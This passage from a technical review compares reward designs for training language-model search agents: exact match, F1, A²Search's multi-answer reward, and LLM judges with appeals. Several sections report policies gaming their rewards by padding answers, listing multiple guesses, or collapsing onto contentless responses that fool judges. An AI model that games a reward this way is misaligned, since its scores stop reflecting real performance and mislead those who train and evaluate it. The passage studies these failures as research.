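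Their final system, Search-R1++, combines the repaired reward with the shorter prompt and REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO. It scored 0.442, compared with 0.403 for their reproduction of Search-R1, which did not fully match the scores that Jin and colleagues had reported. The reward accounts for little of this gain. The shorter prompt raised the score from 0.403 to 0.422, and switching to REINFORCE while keeping exact match raised it to 0.437. Replacing exact match with the repaired F1 reward added the last 0.005.

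The three-billion-parameter model shows the same pattern more clearly. The repaired reward scored 0.024 higher than exact match with PPO, but the difference was only 0.003 with REINFORCE. How much a better reward helps therefore seems to depend heavily on the training algorithm.

### Three rewards on a model with 0.8 billion parameters

Jayadas and colleagues made the most controlled comparison, using a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. They changed only the reward. One version used exact match and another used F1. The third followed *ReSearch* in using F1 but giving correctly formatted responses at least 0.1, even if no words matched.

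They trained each version with three seeds, for nine runs in total, using GRPO and about 20,000 questions from MuSiQue. They tested the models on 51,713 questions from the seven benchmarks Search-R1 used. To check the evaluation program, they ran two published Search-R1 models through it and got within 2.5 percentage points of the reported scores.

The runs had different lengths because the computing budget was limited, so the main comparison uses the best saved version of each model from the first 180 steps, which all nine runs completed. The scores are average exact match.

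| Reward in training | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |
| F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| F1 with minimum | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |

The untrained model scored 0.092, so all nine runs improved it greatly. But the exact-match reward produced the lowest score at every seed, even though exact match was also the measure. It also had the lowest average on F1 and substring match. Xu and colleagues had similarly found that a model trained on F1 did worse on F1. In both cases, the model trained directly on a measure scored lower on it, so a bias in the measure can't explain either result.

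Three seeds can suggest a ranking but not settle it. If the reward made no difference, a reward chosen in advance would have a 1/27 chance (about 4 percent) of coming last at all three seeds, and the chance that one of the three rewards, no matter which, would do so is 1/9. Jayadas and colleagues had chosen exact match in advance as the standard method to test, but they had not registered a prediction that it would come last. A pilot study with a 0.6-billion-parameter model had suggested that F1 with a minimum would be the weakest.

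They also picked the best version of each model on the same questions they used to report its score, which inflates the scores by an unknown amount. F1 beat exact match by 1.2, 1.9 and 6.9 points at the three seeds, and only the last gap is clearly larger than this effect. That gap also shrank with more training, so exact match may just be slower to start. By step 310, the exact-match model with seed 44 had recovered from 0.249 to 0.318, slightly above the best score for F1 with a minimum at that seed (0.309) but below plain F1 (0.352).

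### Why exact match may starve a small model

Jayadas and colleagues suspect that exact match did worse because too many groups contained no success, so the model learned nothing from them. At a success rate of 5 percent, roughly where these runs started, about 77 percent of groups contain no success. At 20 percent, close to the highest rate the runs reached in training, the share falls to about 33 percent. A larger model may start well above that, and at 30 percent the share is only about 17 percent. This would explain why exact match works for larger models and does poorly for small ones.

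F1 can help because it scores wrong answers that share some words with the reference higher than those that share none. Jayadas and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but exact match produced the smallest updates of the three rewards at every seed, as the explanation predicts. Updates stayed stable in all nine runs, so unstable training is not the reason exact match did worse.

Even if the hypothesis is correct, larger groups of attempts are a possible alternative to a softer reward. At a 5 percent success rate, increasing the number of attempts per question from five to 16 would reduce the share of groups with no success from 77 to 44 percent. Jayadas and colleagues mention this option but did not test it. Each extra attempt also adds searches and generated text.

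Their data point to a more specific problem with exact match, which gives a completed wrong answer the same 0 as an attempt cut off at the token limit. At the start of training, 72 to 75 percent of attempts produced no valid answer, mostly because the model reached the limit of 8,192 tokens. F1 gives some completed wrong answers partial credit, and the third reward gives every well-formed one at least 0.1, so both encourage the model to finish even when it can't yet find the right answer.

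The models' behaviour after training fits this account. On the benchmarks that require several facts, 22.8 percent of attempts by models trained on exact match ended without a usable answer, compared with 12.7 percent for F1 and 5.0 percent for F1 with a minimum. Among attempts that used two searches and finished, the exact-match models were right 38.6 percent of the time, compared with 37.8 and 34.1 percent for the others. This comparison may overstate the exact-match models' accuracy, because the questions they failed to finish could have been the harder ones. Still, it suggests that they scored lower mainly because they answered fewer questions.

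Unfinished attempts also use more searches and tokens. In the longest runs, the F1-trained model's searches per question fell from 6.6 to 3.4, and its token count fell from 6,435 to 3,694. The model trained on exact match ended close to where it had started, with 6.2 searches and 6,031 tokens.

However, a reward for finishing can make training look more successful than it is. At seed 44, F1 with a minimum had the highest training reward of the three versions, 0.358, but the lowest peak rate of exact matches during training, 20.5 percent. Part of the reward came from wrong answers in the right format, so a rising reward curve under this rule may only show that the model has learned the format.

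### Why the results conflict

In both studies, the reward that performed worse produced a policy that often failed to answer, but that reward was F1 for Xu and colleagues and exact match for Jayadas and colleagues. The answers that each policy did complete were about as accurate as before, or as those from policies trained with the other rewards.

Model size can't fully explain the disagreement, because F1 performed better in R1-Searcher's comparison at seven billion parameters and worse in Xu and colleagues' comparison at the same size. The lack of a format reward does not explain it either. Plain F1 has no protection against missing answers, yet it caused no collapse in the 0.8-billion-parameter model. *ZEROSEARCH* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) also used F1 without a format reward to train three- and seven-billion-parameter agents, and reports that their responses remained well formed.

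The effects of the remaining differences between the studies are hard to separate. Xu and colleagues compared the rewards using PPO, while Jayadas and colleagues used GRPO and Sun and colleagues mostly used REINFORCE. GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every attempt fails. PPO does not use groups, so a failed attempt still gets a negative advantage if the value model predicted a better result. Exact match should therefore do relatively better under PPO, as it did. But none of these studies compared plain F1 with exact match under both PPO and GRPO, and their training questions, prompts, length limits and model generations also differed.

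Chance may also have contributed to exact match's lead over F1 in Xu and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter model. That lead was 0.031, and they report only one score per reward. Jayadas and colleagues trained with the exact-match reward and got scores from 0.249 to 0.301, a range of 0.052, by changing only the seed. A larger model might vary less between seeds, but a single score per reward can't rule out chance. Jayadas and colleagues say it is still unknown what triggers answer avoidance.

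When choosing a reward, it helps to track the share of attempts that end in an answer. If the score falls while accuracy among completed answers stays stable, the reward needs a penalty for missing answers or a bonus for finishing. Loosening or tightening the matching rule may not help.

### Padding, lists and long answers

Partial credit creates another problem when the reward does not penalise extra words. In *MASKSEARCH*, Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with different rewards. The first reward was recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. The model trained on it learned to add large amounts of irrelevant text, since extra words could raise recall but never lower it. Its recall was good, but its answers did notably worse than those of the other models when judged by a language model.

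Wu and colleagues then subtracted a penalty for length. If |*a*| is the length of the answer and |*r*| the length of the reference, the new reward was:

$$R = \text{recall} - 0.2\,\min\!\left(\max\!\left(\log_2\frac{|a|}{8|r|},\,0\right),\,4\right)$$

Answers became much shorter, but the model now listed several candidates within the permitted length. The formula penalizes an answer only when it is more than eight times as long as the reference, so the model can list eight candidates of similar length without penalty. Each further doubling lowers the reward by 0.2. Listing 16 candidates instead of eight therefore raises the expected reward if it increases the chance of including the reference by more than 20 percentage points.

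The penalty also reaches its maximum of 0.8 when the answer is 128 times as long as the reference. A longer answer that contains every word of the reference still gets a reward of 0.2, while a short wrong answer with no matching words gets 0. A stricter penalty might have worked better, but Wu and colleagues switched to a reward from a judge model. This raised the judged score by 34.71 over plain recall and by 19.48 over recall with the penalty.

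Sun and colleagues report a similar problem with what they call an exact-match reward. They train a search agent without a real search engine by having another language model write the passages. In early experiments, the policy wrote excessively long answers, which raised its chance of including the correct one, so they switched to F1.

Strict exact match could not have rewarded this behaviour, because a short reference never matches a long answer. Sun and colleagues define exact match in this strict sense for evaluation, but when they describe the reward, they do not define the rule used in the early experiments. The behaviour they describe fits substring match. Xu and colleagues provide further evidence against strict matching as the cause, since they found that F1 produced answers about 18 percent longer than exact match did in the early, stable part of training. The ZeroSearch result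 is therefore better evidence about lenient matching than about exact match.

F1 makes long lists less attractive, but it doesn't remove the incentive to hedge. Suppose the policy has three one-word candidates, each equally likely to be the reference, and can list them separated only by commas, which the program removes before scoring. The table shows the average reward for each choice.

| Answer | Exact match | F1 | Substring match or recall |
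|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Two candidates | 0 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| All three | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

A list of all three one-word candidates always contains the reference answer. Its precision is 1/3 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.5, compared with an expected score of 1/3 for guessing one candidate. With two candidates, listing both gives a higher expected F1 than giving only the first whenever the second is more than half as likely as the first. Joining them with "or" adds a third word, which removes this advantage.

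This calculation shows which answers F1 rewards, but not whether trained models learn to give them. The longer answers in Xu and colleagues' experiment could include some hedging, but they could equally contain harmless descriptive words. When a question has a single short reference answer, exact match gives the model no reason to list several candidates, because every such list earns 0.

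## A²Search: a reward for questions with several correct answers

Exact match can reject a correct answer because it paraphrases the reference, or because the question is ambiguous and the reference is a different correct answer. For example, someone asked Google when the movie *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* came out. It premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November. A better equivalence test would match "November 16, 2001" to "16 November 2001", but it should not match either to "4 November 2001". If the reference list has only the premiere date, the cinema date gets no reward until someone adds it to the list.

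The example comes from *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), for which annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions from NQ-Open. More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had several answers. Often the question described more than one event, such as the film's two openings, or used a name shared by more than one person, such as the football players Clay Matthews Jr. and Clay Matthews III. *AmbigQA* stores each answer as a set of equivalent strings, so "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Jeffrey Jordan" are in the same set, while the film's two dates are in separate sets.

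People find it hard to make these lists complete. When two annotators worked separately on the same questions, their lists agreed with an F1 of only 60.8 percent. *KARL* (2026), which trains search agents on synthetic questions, avoids the problem by using a filtering model to discard questions that have several valid answers, so the policy is not trained on them. The benchmark *InteractComp* (2025) instead tests whether an agent recognizes that a question is ambiguous and asks for the missing details.

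### How A²Search finds the missing answers

*A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) kept the ambiguous questions and used language models to add answers to their reference lists. It started with 49,938 training questions from MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Natural Questions. Five existing search agents from the ReSearch and Search-R1 families each attempted every question 16 times, producing 3.99 million rollouts.

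The language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct then compared every answer with the reference. Zhang and colleagues discarded an agent's 16 rollouts for a question if all the answers matched, because they contained nothing new, or if none matched, because they assumed that the agent could not solve the question. They therefore kept non-matching answers only from agents that had also found the reference at least once. After they removed duplicates, 208,829 rollouts remained, covering 33,997 questions.

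This filter uses finding the reference answer as a sign of competence, which works badly if the reference is wrong or if every agent answers the other reading of the question. The filter then removes the question's candidate answers, and the question goes into training with only its original reference.

Next, four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and o4-mini) checked whether the retrieved passages supported each remaining answer. They were told to ignore the agent's reasoning and any outside knowledge, and to accept an answer that fit one reasonable reading of the question. To decide how many of the four had to agree, two of the researchers judged 100 randomly chosen answers at each threshold.

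| Votes required | Rollouts kept | Valid according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,986 | 64% |
| 2 | 36,096 | 79% |
| 3 | 19,529 | 96% |
| 4 | 9,655 | 99% |

Zhang and colleagues chose a threshold of three votes. With a sample of 100, the true share of valid answers could be from about 90 to 98 percent. The table implies that this threshold discards about half of the valid answers that at least one model had supported.

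Finally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet grouped answers with the same meaning, and each group became one answer with a list of aliases. About 19 percent of the training questions gained at least one alternative answer. The share was 27.6 percent for MuSiQue, 19.3 percent for Natural Questions and 7.2 percent for 2WikiMultiHopQA. Human annotators found several answers to 47 percent of the AmbigQA training questions, which also come from Natural Questions, so the automatic method probably misses many more alternatives than it invents.

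The method needs no human annotators, but it does need millions of rollouts with searches and more than 800,000 checks by commercial models.

### Scoring a list of answers

The prompt allows the policy to submit up to three answers. To score them, Zhang and colleagues use answer-level F1, a measure adapted from AmbigQA that counts whole answers instead of words. Let *m* be the number of answers submitted, *n* the number of distinct reference answers, and *h* the number of distinct reference answers that the submission matches. Precision is *h*/*m*, recall is *h*/*n*, and their harmonic mean simplifies to:

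$$\text{AnsF1} = \frac{2h}{m+n}$$

The reward is 0 if the format is invalid and 0.1 if the format is valid but no answer matches. If at least one answer matches, the reward is:

$$R = 1 - \alpha\,(1 - \text{AnsF1})$$

The constant α determines how much reward an imperfect list loses, and is 0.4 in the main experiments. The table applies the rule to the Harry Potter question, assuming that both dates are reference answers and that "November 16, 2001" is a listed alias of the second.

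| Answers submitted | Precision | Recall | AnsF1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2001; 16 November 2001 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 November 2001; 16 November 2001; 2002 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 16 November 2001 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 16 November 2001; November 16, 2001 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2002 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

If a model writes the cinema date in two ways, both wordings match the same reference and count as one hit. The second wording leaves recall unchanged and halves precision, which lowers the reward from 0.87 to 0.80. The original AmbigQA formula counts every submitted answer that matches, so it would count both wordings unless someone removed the duplicate first.

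The policy therefore can't raise its score by rewording an answer that already matches, but it can by listing different guesses. Suppose a question has one reference and the policy has three equally likely candidates. Submitting one gives an expected reward of 0.40, submitting two gives 0.61, and submitting all three gives 0.80. AnsF1 penalizes each extra guess, as recall-based rewards do not, but with α at 0.4 the penalty is small. Adding a second candidate raises the expected reward whenever it is more than about one sixth as likely as the first. With AnsF1 alone, the threshold would be one half, as it is for word-overlap F1.

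When Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.2, the number of answers the policy gave per question rose quickly during training. At 0.8, the policy gave almost exactly one answer throughout, even though about a fifth of the questions had more than one correct answer. They chose 0.4 as a compromise.

The trained seven-billion-parameter model seems to guess on difficult questions. It gives one answer to 75 percent of questions across the eight test benchmarks, but on MuSiQue it gives several answers to 47 percent. The automatic method found alternatives for only 19.7 percent of the MuSiQue test questions. Some of the extra answers may be valid ones that the method missed. But 6.9 percent of the MuSiQue responses contain more than three answers despite the limit in the prompt, and the reported averages imply that these lists contain about 11 answers each. A list of 11 answers that includes the only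 reference answer still earns a reward of 0.67.

Other rewards for multiple answers handle extra guesses differently. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) asks for a fixed number of distinct answers and rewards the number of correct ones. It does not penalize wrong ones, which suits a task such as listing possible diagnoses. On a medical dataset, a model trained this way gave 0.79 correct diagnoses per list of three, compared with 0.62 for three separate attempts by a model trained to give one answer. But its first answer was correct 42 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a single answer from the other model.

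*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) uses recall as the reward when a training question has several reference answers and precision when it has one. The policy has to learn when to give several answers. The method depends on good labels, because the reward penalises a valid second answer if an ambiguous question has only one reference. A²Search has the same weakness, since a valid answer missing from the references lowers precision.

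### Results on eight benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters using GRPO and 16 rollouts per question. For comparison, they trained SinSearch on the same questions with only the original reference answers and prompted it to give one answer. The table gives AnsF1 in percent for the seven-billion-parameter models. The first two score columns use exact match to identify hits, and the last uses Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as a judge.

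| Benchmark | SinSearch, exact match | A²Search, exact match | A²Search, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 45.6 | 49.5 | 71.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 57.6 | 62.3 | 67.8 |
| MuSiQue | 25.4 | 30.1 | 44.7 |
| Bamboogle | 48.8 | 51.7 | 67.2 |
| Natural Questions | 49.3 | 51.4 | 70.4 |
| TriviaQA | 66.2 | 67.8 | 81.3 |
| PopQA | 50.5 | 52.5 | 57.3 |
| AmbigQA | 44.6 | 48.1 | 56.6 |

A²Search beat SinSearch on all eight benchmarks. On the first four, whose questions require combining several facts, it averaged 48.4 percent, compared with 44.4 for SinSearch and 46.2 for a ReSearch model with 32 billion parameters. On the other four, A²Search averaged 55.0 percent and SinSearch averaged 52.6. A²Search made 4.14 searches per question on the first four benchmarks, compared with 3.03 for the seven-billion-parameter Search-R1.

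A²Search's average on the first four benchmarks rises from 48.4 to 62.7 percent when the judge decides what counts as a hit. Both scores use the same references, so the 14.3-point gap comes from answers that the judge considers equivalent to a reference but that don't match it as strings. These are paraphrases if the judge is right, but any wrong answers it accepts also widen the gap. SinSearch has a similar gap of 13.1 points, from 44.4 to 57.5, so training with alternative answers did not reduce the paraphrase problem. Neither score gives credit for a correct answer that is missing from the benchmark's references.

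The improvement over SinSearch is harder to interpret because it may reflect both better handling of ambiguity and more guessing. Most of these benchmarks store one reference answer per question, so a model that is unsure about an unambiguous question can raise its expected AnsF1 by submitting two candidates.

AmbigQA is the better test because people listed the alternative answers. A²Search scored 3.5 points higher there than SinSearch and found 43.2 percent of the listed answers, compared with 38.4 percent for SinSearch. Although A²Search was not trained on AmbigQA, it roughly equalled a model that Zhang and colleagues had trained on AmbigQA's human-made lists (48.1 against 47.5 in AnsF1). That model averaged only 31.1 percent on the first four benchmarks, though it had trained on about a fifth as many questions, most of them simpler.

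### Doubtful alternatives and unlisted wordings

The checking models decide whether retrieved passages support an answer, not whether the answer is true or fits the question. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples of ambiguity shows the difference. A MuSiQue question asks who ranked Islamic philosophy's most influential figure among the greatest thinkers. The reference answer is George Sarton, who described Avicenna that way. The alternative is Oliver Leaman, who, according to the retrieved passage, considered Mulla Sadra arguably the most important and influential Muslim philosopher of the last four hundred years. But the question is about the greatest thinkers, and the passage does not report that Leaman ranked Mulla Sadra among them.

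In other examples, the answers differ only in their level of detail. One question asks where an Ottoman sultan died. The reference is Constantinople, and the alternative is the Çırağan Palace, which is in that city. If these count as two references, a model that gives only one of them gets an AnsF1 of 0.67 and has to give both the city and the palace to get 1.

Alternative answers from a different source would have different gaps. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025) generates ambiguous questions and their answer lists from Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia. Human checkers found the answers generally reliable, but the lists can omit correct answers where Wikidata is incomplete or out of date.

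The training reward also still compares strings to check each answer against the list. An alternative answer's aliases include only the wordings that the five agents produced. If the list contains "16 November 2001" but not "Nov. 16, 2001", the second wording scores no hit and earns 0.1 on its own. This encourages the policy to submit both wordings when either might be on the list. The rule against counting synonyms twice removes the benefit of a second wording only if the first has already matched.

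*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same lead author, uses a language model instead of string matching to decide whether an answer is correct. It also rewards the agent for declining to answer when it lacks evidence, with a larger reward on questions the agent seldom gets right. In the best setting, the share of the agent's answers that were correct rose from 55.9 to 66.2 percent, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 55.2 to 52.9 percent. The reward for declining has to be set carefully, because a model trained from scratch with a fixed reward of only 0.05 declined 99.9 percent of the questions.

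## Language models as judges of whether two answers are equivalent

A language model acting as a judge can replace the string comparison, which methods with longer reference lists, such as A²Search, still use. The training program sends the judge the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and the judge returns a verdict, usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Because the judge receives the question, it can assess whether a missing detail matters, which string rules cannot. The judges described here only decide whether a short answer is correct, while some others score long responses against a rubric.

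### Prompted judges, trained verifiers and appeals

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model with a written instruction. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) train models to answer questions about images. In *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, they report that simply asking a judge whether two answers are equivalent gives verdicts that vary too much. Their judge instead follows a fixed procedure. It identifies the type of answer, extracts the final answer from the response and applies a comparison suited to that type. For some answers, it writes a complete sentence based on the question and the reference, then checks whether the response means the same thing. The same procedure covers most questions, so nobody has to write separate instructions for each.

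A trained verifier is a model fine-tuned specifically to judge whether two answers are equivalent, and it can be much smaller than a general-purpose judge. TinyV, which reviews rejected answers in mathematics, has 1.5 billion parameters. Using a more accurate verifier does not always produce a much better policy. Gupta and Joshi cite xVerify, a trained verifier that classified answers far more accurately than a common rule checker but raised the policy's score by only 0.8 points when it replaced the rule checker as the reward.

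In a mixed design, a rule decides first and a model such as TinyV reviews only the rejections, since rules rarely accept wrong answers.

### Judge rewards for search agents

Wan and colleagues compared a judge with word-overlap F1 as the training reward for a seven-billion-parameter agent that searched the live web. They changed only the reward and trained each version three times. The judge was Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, an inexpensive Google model. On 1,176 test questions from ten benchmarks, agents trained with the judge did much better than those trained with F1. A small bonus for wrong answers in the right format made almost no difference.

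Their final agent answered 71.1 percent of the test questions correctly, compared with 61.4 percent for the agent trained on F1. But they had also changed the training algorithm, improved the training questions and let the agent recover from errors during testing, so the judge accounts for only part of that gain. They did not train a version on exact match.

Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger model from the same family as the training judge, graded the test answers, which could favour a policy trained with that judge. The two models agreed on 97.62 percent of the answers. Wan and colleagues read the 28 disagreements and found the smaller model wrong in 15 and the larger in 13. This comparison can't reveal errors that both models make, but the researchers also checked 100 of the larger model's verdicts by hand and mostly agreed with them. Training with GPT-5 Nano, an OpenAI model, as the judge worked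 about as well. If the policy had mainly learned to fit Gemini's grading biases, training with an OpenAI judge should have worked less well.

In MASKSEARCH, the judge reward's lead of 19 to 35 points over the recall rewards is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B both as the judge during training and to score the trained models, so the policy may have learned both to answer better and to write answers that this judge accepts. The recall rewards were also weak baselines because policies had learned to exploit them, and the experiment did not include exact match or F1.

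### Training without reference answers

The judge in *SanSi* receives no reference answer. SanSi is a small language model that chooses among options listed in its prompt and returns a probability for each, without generating text. It can apply the same layers up to eight times before deciding, with each pass called a loop. Its decisions become more accurate over the first few loops, so the researchers could read the probabilities after one, two, four or eight loops to get judges of different quality from one model.

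They used these judges to train SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA. At each of 400 steps, the program drew eight questions and sampled eight answers to each. It listed the distinct answers to a question as options in a single call to SanSi and used the probability of each option as that answer's reward. GRPO then computed the advantages as usual. They trained three models with each of the four judges, using a different seed for each model.

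Claude Sonnet 5.5, another language model used only for evaluation, compared the answers to 3,000 test questions with the reference answers. It labelled each answer correct, partial, hedged or wrong, and only the first label counted as correct. The grader accepted all 9,144 answers that matched a reference exactly, and rejected all 499 answers that the researchers had paired with a different question. When it graded 500 answers again with a reworded instruction, it gave 97.4 percent of them the same label.

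The table shows the average results. All scores are percentages except the answer length.

| Judge used in training | Graded correct | Exact match | F1 | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 37.0 | 32.5 | 39.5 | 2.6 |
| One loop | 37.5 | 9.6 | 29.1 | 5.5 |
| Two loops | 46.0 | 19.6 | 39.5 | 4.3 |
| Four loops | 51.1 | 29.4 | 45.8 | 3.9 |
| Eight loops | 52.1 | 32.2 | 47.3 | 3.6 |

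Training with the eight-loop judge raised the share of correct answers by 15.1 points but did not improve exact match. Training with the one-loop judge produced the run mentioned earlier, in which exact match collapsed while correctness barely changed. The grader accepted every exact match, so the table also shows what share of correct answers exact match rejected. This share was 12 percent before training, 38 percent after training with the eight-loop judge and 74 percent after training with the one-loop judge. All these models started from the same weights and answered the same questions, so the false negative rate of exact match depends heavily on the style a policy has learned.

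The longer answers mostly added correct details. For example, a model wrote "Dr. Socrates (1935)" where the reference was "Dr. Socrates". After training with the eight-loop judge, 17.5 percent of answers contained the reference plus other words, up from 2.0 percent, and the grader accepted 95.6 percent of these longer answers. The grader labelled at most 0.7 percent of answers as hedged under any of the rewards, so the models rarely listed several guesses to improve their chances.

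Part of the reason is how the program built the list of options. If an answer had at least two words, the program treated a version with one extra word as the same option, and both earned the same reward. The reward therefore did not favor the shorter version. This does not explain why the policy started writing longer answers.

The one-loop judge probably failed because it ranked answers less reliably. During the first 20 training steps, it gave an answer that matched the reference a higher reward than one that did not in about 78 percent of comparisons, compared with about 91 percent for the eight-loop judge. With the one-loop judge, the total share of correct answers barely changed, but it rose by 11.6 points on questions that chain one fact to another and fell by 6.8 points on questions that require looking up facts about two things before comparing them. With the eight-loop judge, the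 share rose most on questions that require inferring a relationship from two facts, from 15.3 to 45.6 percent.

The experiment used one policy and one dataset, and it included no model trained on exact match or with a judge that had the reference answers. It therefore shows that a model can learn from a judge that has no reference answers, but not that this works better than string matching. The method may also become less reliable as policies improve. In a test cited by Gupta and Joshi, another verifier without references rejected 68 percent of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a stronger model's.

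### Appeals from rejected answers

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the mixed design on mathematics. They used a rule to extract the final answer and check whether it numerically equaled the reference. They then sent a random tenth of the rejected answers to TinyV, a step they call an appeal.

The program also uses the appeals to estimate the rule's false negative rate. Suppose the rule accepts 200 of 1,000 answers and rejects 800. The program appeals 80 of the rejections, and TinyV overturns five. Since the program appealed only a tenth of the rejections, it estimates that the rule missed 50 correct answers in total. If the 200 accepted answers are all correct, the false negative rate is 50 out of 250, or 20 percent. The program averages this estimate over time because the policy keeps changing.

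Cai and colleagues then used the estimate to correct the update. If *r* is the rule's verdict, 1 or 0, and FN is the estimated false negative rate, each answer gets the weight:

$$w = r - (1 - \text{FN})$$

At a false negative rate of 20 percent, an accepted answer gets a weight of +0.2 and a rejected one gets −0.8. The rule accepts 80 percent of correct answers, so their weights average zero. Wrong answers get −0.8 if the rule never accepts them. The update therefore makes wrong answers less probable, and because probabilities add up to one, correct answers become more probable.

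The weights have to replace GRPO's usual advantages, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which would cancel the constant 1 − FN and leave the ordinary update. A second correction also uses the false positive rate, FP, and estimates the true reward as (*r* − FP)/*J*, where *J* = 1 − FN − FP. Normalising within the group would cancel this correction too.

They trained four models with each of four methods. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks.

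| Model | Untrained | Rule | Judge alone | Rule with appeals | Appeals and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The judge alone did worse than the rule for every model, and it left the Llama model below its starting score. Appeals without the correction beat the rule for only one of the four models. Appeals with the correction did best for every model, beating the rule by 1.4 to 2.4 points.

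Error rates on the MATH-500 benchmark help explain the judge's poor results. Gupta and Joshi, citing the study by Cai and colleagues, report that a judge accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones. A rule checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 percent of correct ones. This gives *J* = 0.50 for the judge and 0.90 for the rule checker. If the errors had been random at these rates, the Llama model should still have improved, though more slowly. Its decline suggests that some of the judge's errors were systematic.

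Using the same figures, suppose that judge reviewed every answer the rule rejected, and the two made their errors independently. The combined system would reject only 1.7 percent of correct answers but accept 33.6 percent of wrong ones, so *J* would fall from 0.90 to 0.65. For this rule, such appeals would raise *J* only if the judge accepted fewer than about 9 percent of wrong answers.

A stricter rule rejects more correct answers, so a judge that reviews its rejections has more errors to correct. The string-based checker that missed 65 percent of correct answers to science questions could benefit even from a judge that accepts up to about 54 percent of wrong ones. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that combining a rule with a model helped more in science than in mathematics. Exact match also misses many correct answers to factual questions when the answers are long, so having a judge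 review its rejections may help there too, but Cai and colleagues did not test this.

Gupta and Joshi say that TinyV's false positive rate is unknown. When the smallest Qwen model was trained with appeals alone, TinyV reviewed 8.1 percent of all answers and overturned 23 percent of the rejections it saw. If the reviewed rejections were a random tenth of all rejections, the rule would have missed about half of the correct answers. Huang and colleagues found that rules missed 7 to 14 percent of correct answers in mathematics, so either this rule was unusually strict or TinyV accepted many wrong answers. Either way, the appeals changed less than 2 percent of the rewards, so they had little chance to help. Accuracy did rise when Xu and colleagues had TinyV review every rejected answer.

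The benefit of the correction may have little to do with the estimated error rate. Cai and colleagues point out that subtracting a constant from the reward does not change the average direction of a simple policy-gradient update. But the corrected version also dropped GRPO's normalisation within each group, so even a group in which every answer failed could change the model. The comparison does not separate the effect of this change from that of the estimate. In another test, the actual false negative rate was 20 percent, and using any estimate from 10 to 30 percent made little difference, which suggests that an accurate estimate is not essential.

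### How judges reward empty responses

Judges often err by accepting wrong answers, although some are too strict. Gupta and Joshi mention a reward model that accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones. A more serious problem is that many judges accept certain responses that contain no answer. In one study, Llama-3-70B accepted such responses 80.6 percent of the time on average, and Qwen2.5-72B 66.8 percent. The rates were lower for OpenAI's GPT-4o (14.6 percent) and o1 (6.0 percent), but larger judges did not reliably accept fewer of these responses.

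Policies can learn to produce these responses during training. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94.26 percent of the policy's outputs became the same contentless phrase. In another experiment on mathematics, five of ten runs with different seeds collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly onto contentless outputs. The other five did not, so a single run without collapse is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

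Training a verifier for the task does not necessarily prevent the policy from exploiting it. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a verifier that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, but around step 450 its reward began to diverge from the policy's true performance. The policy did not exploit a verifier that gave a score without writing out reasoning. A vulnerable judge does not always cause training to collapse. Wu and colleagues reported stable training with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, even though it was one of the models that contentless responses often fooled.

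### Why random errors do less harm

Systematic errors like these can grow during training, unlike random ones. Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at a question. Two are correct, five are wrong and one is a contentless response that the judge always accepts. The mean reward is 3/8, so the contentless response gets an advantage of +1.29, the same as each correct answer. The seven genuine attempts have an average advantage of −0.18 because five of them received no reward. The update therefore makes the contentless response more common.

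Training can turn a judge error that initially affects few responses into one that affects all of them. As contentless answers become more common, the judge's false positive rate rises. Once all eight attempts are contentless, every advantage is zero, and the reward no longer pushes the policy back toward genuine answers.

Random errors do not build up like this, because a wrong answer that earns a reward once will usually earn 0 the next time. Egashira and colleagues' experiments on decimal sums support this explanation. When their verifier accepted a particular pattern only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it, because the pattern earned too little compared with solving the problem.

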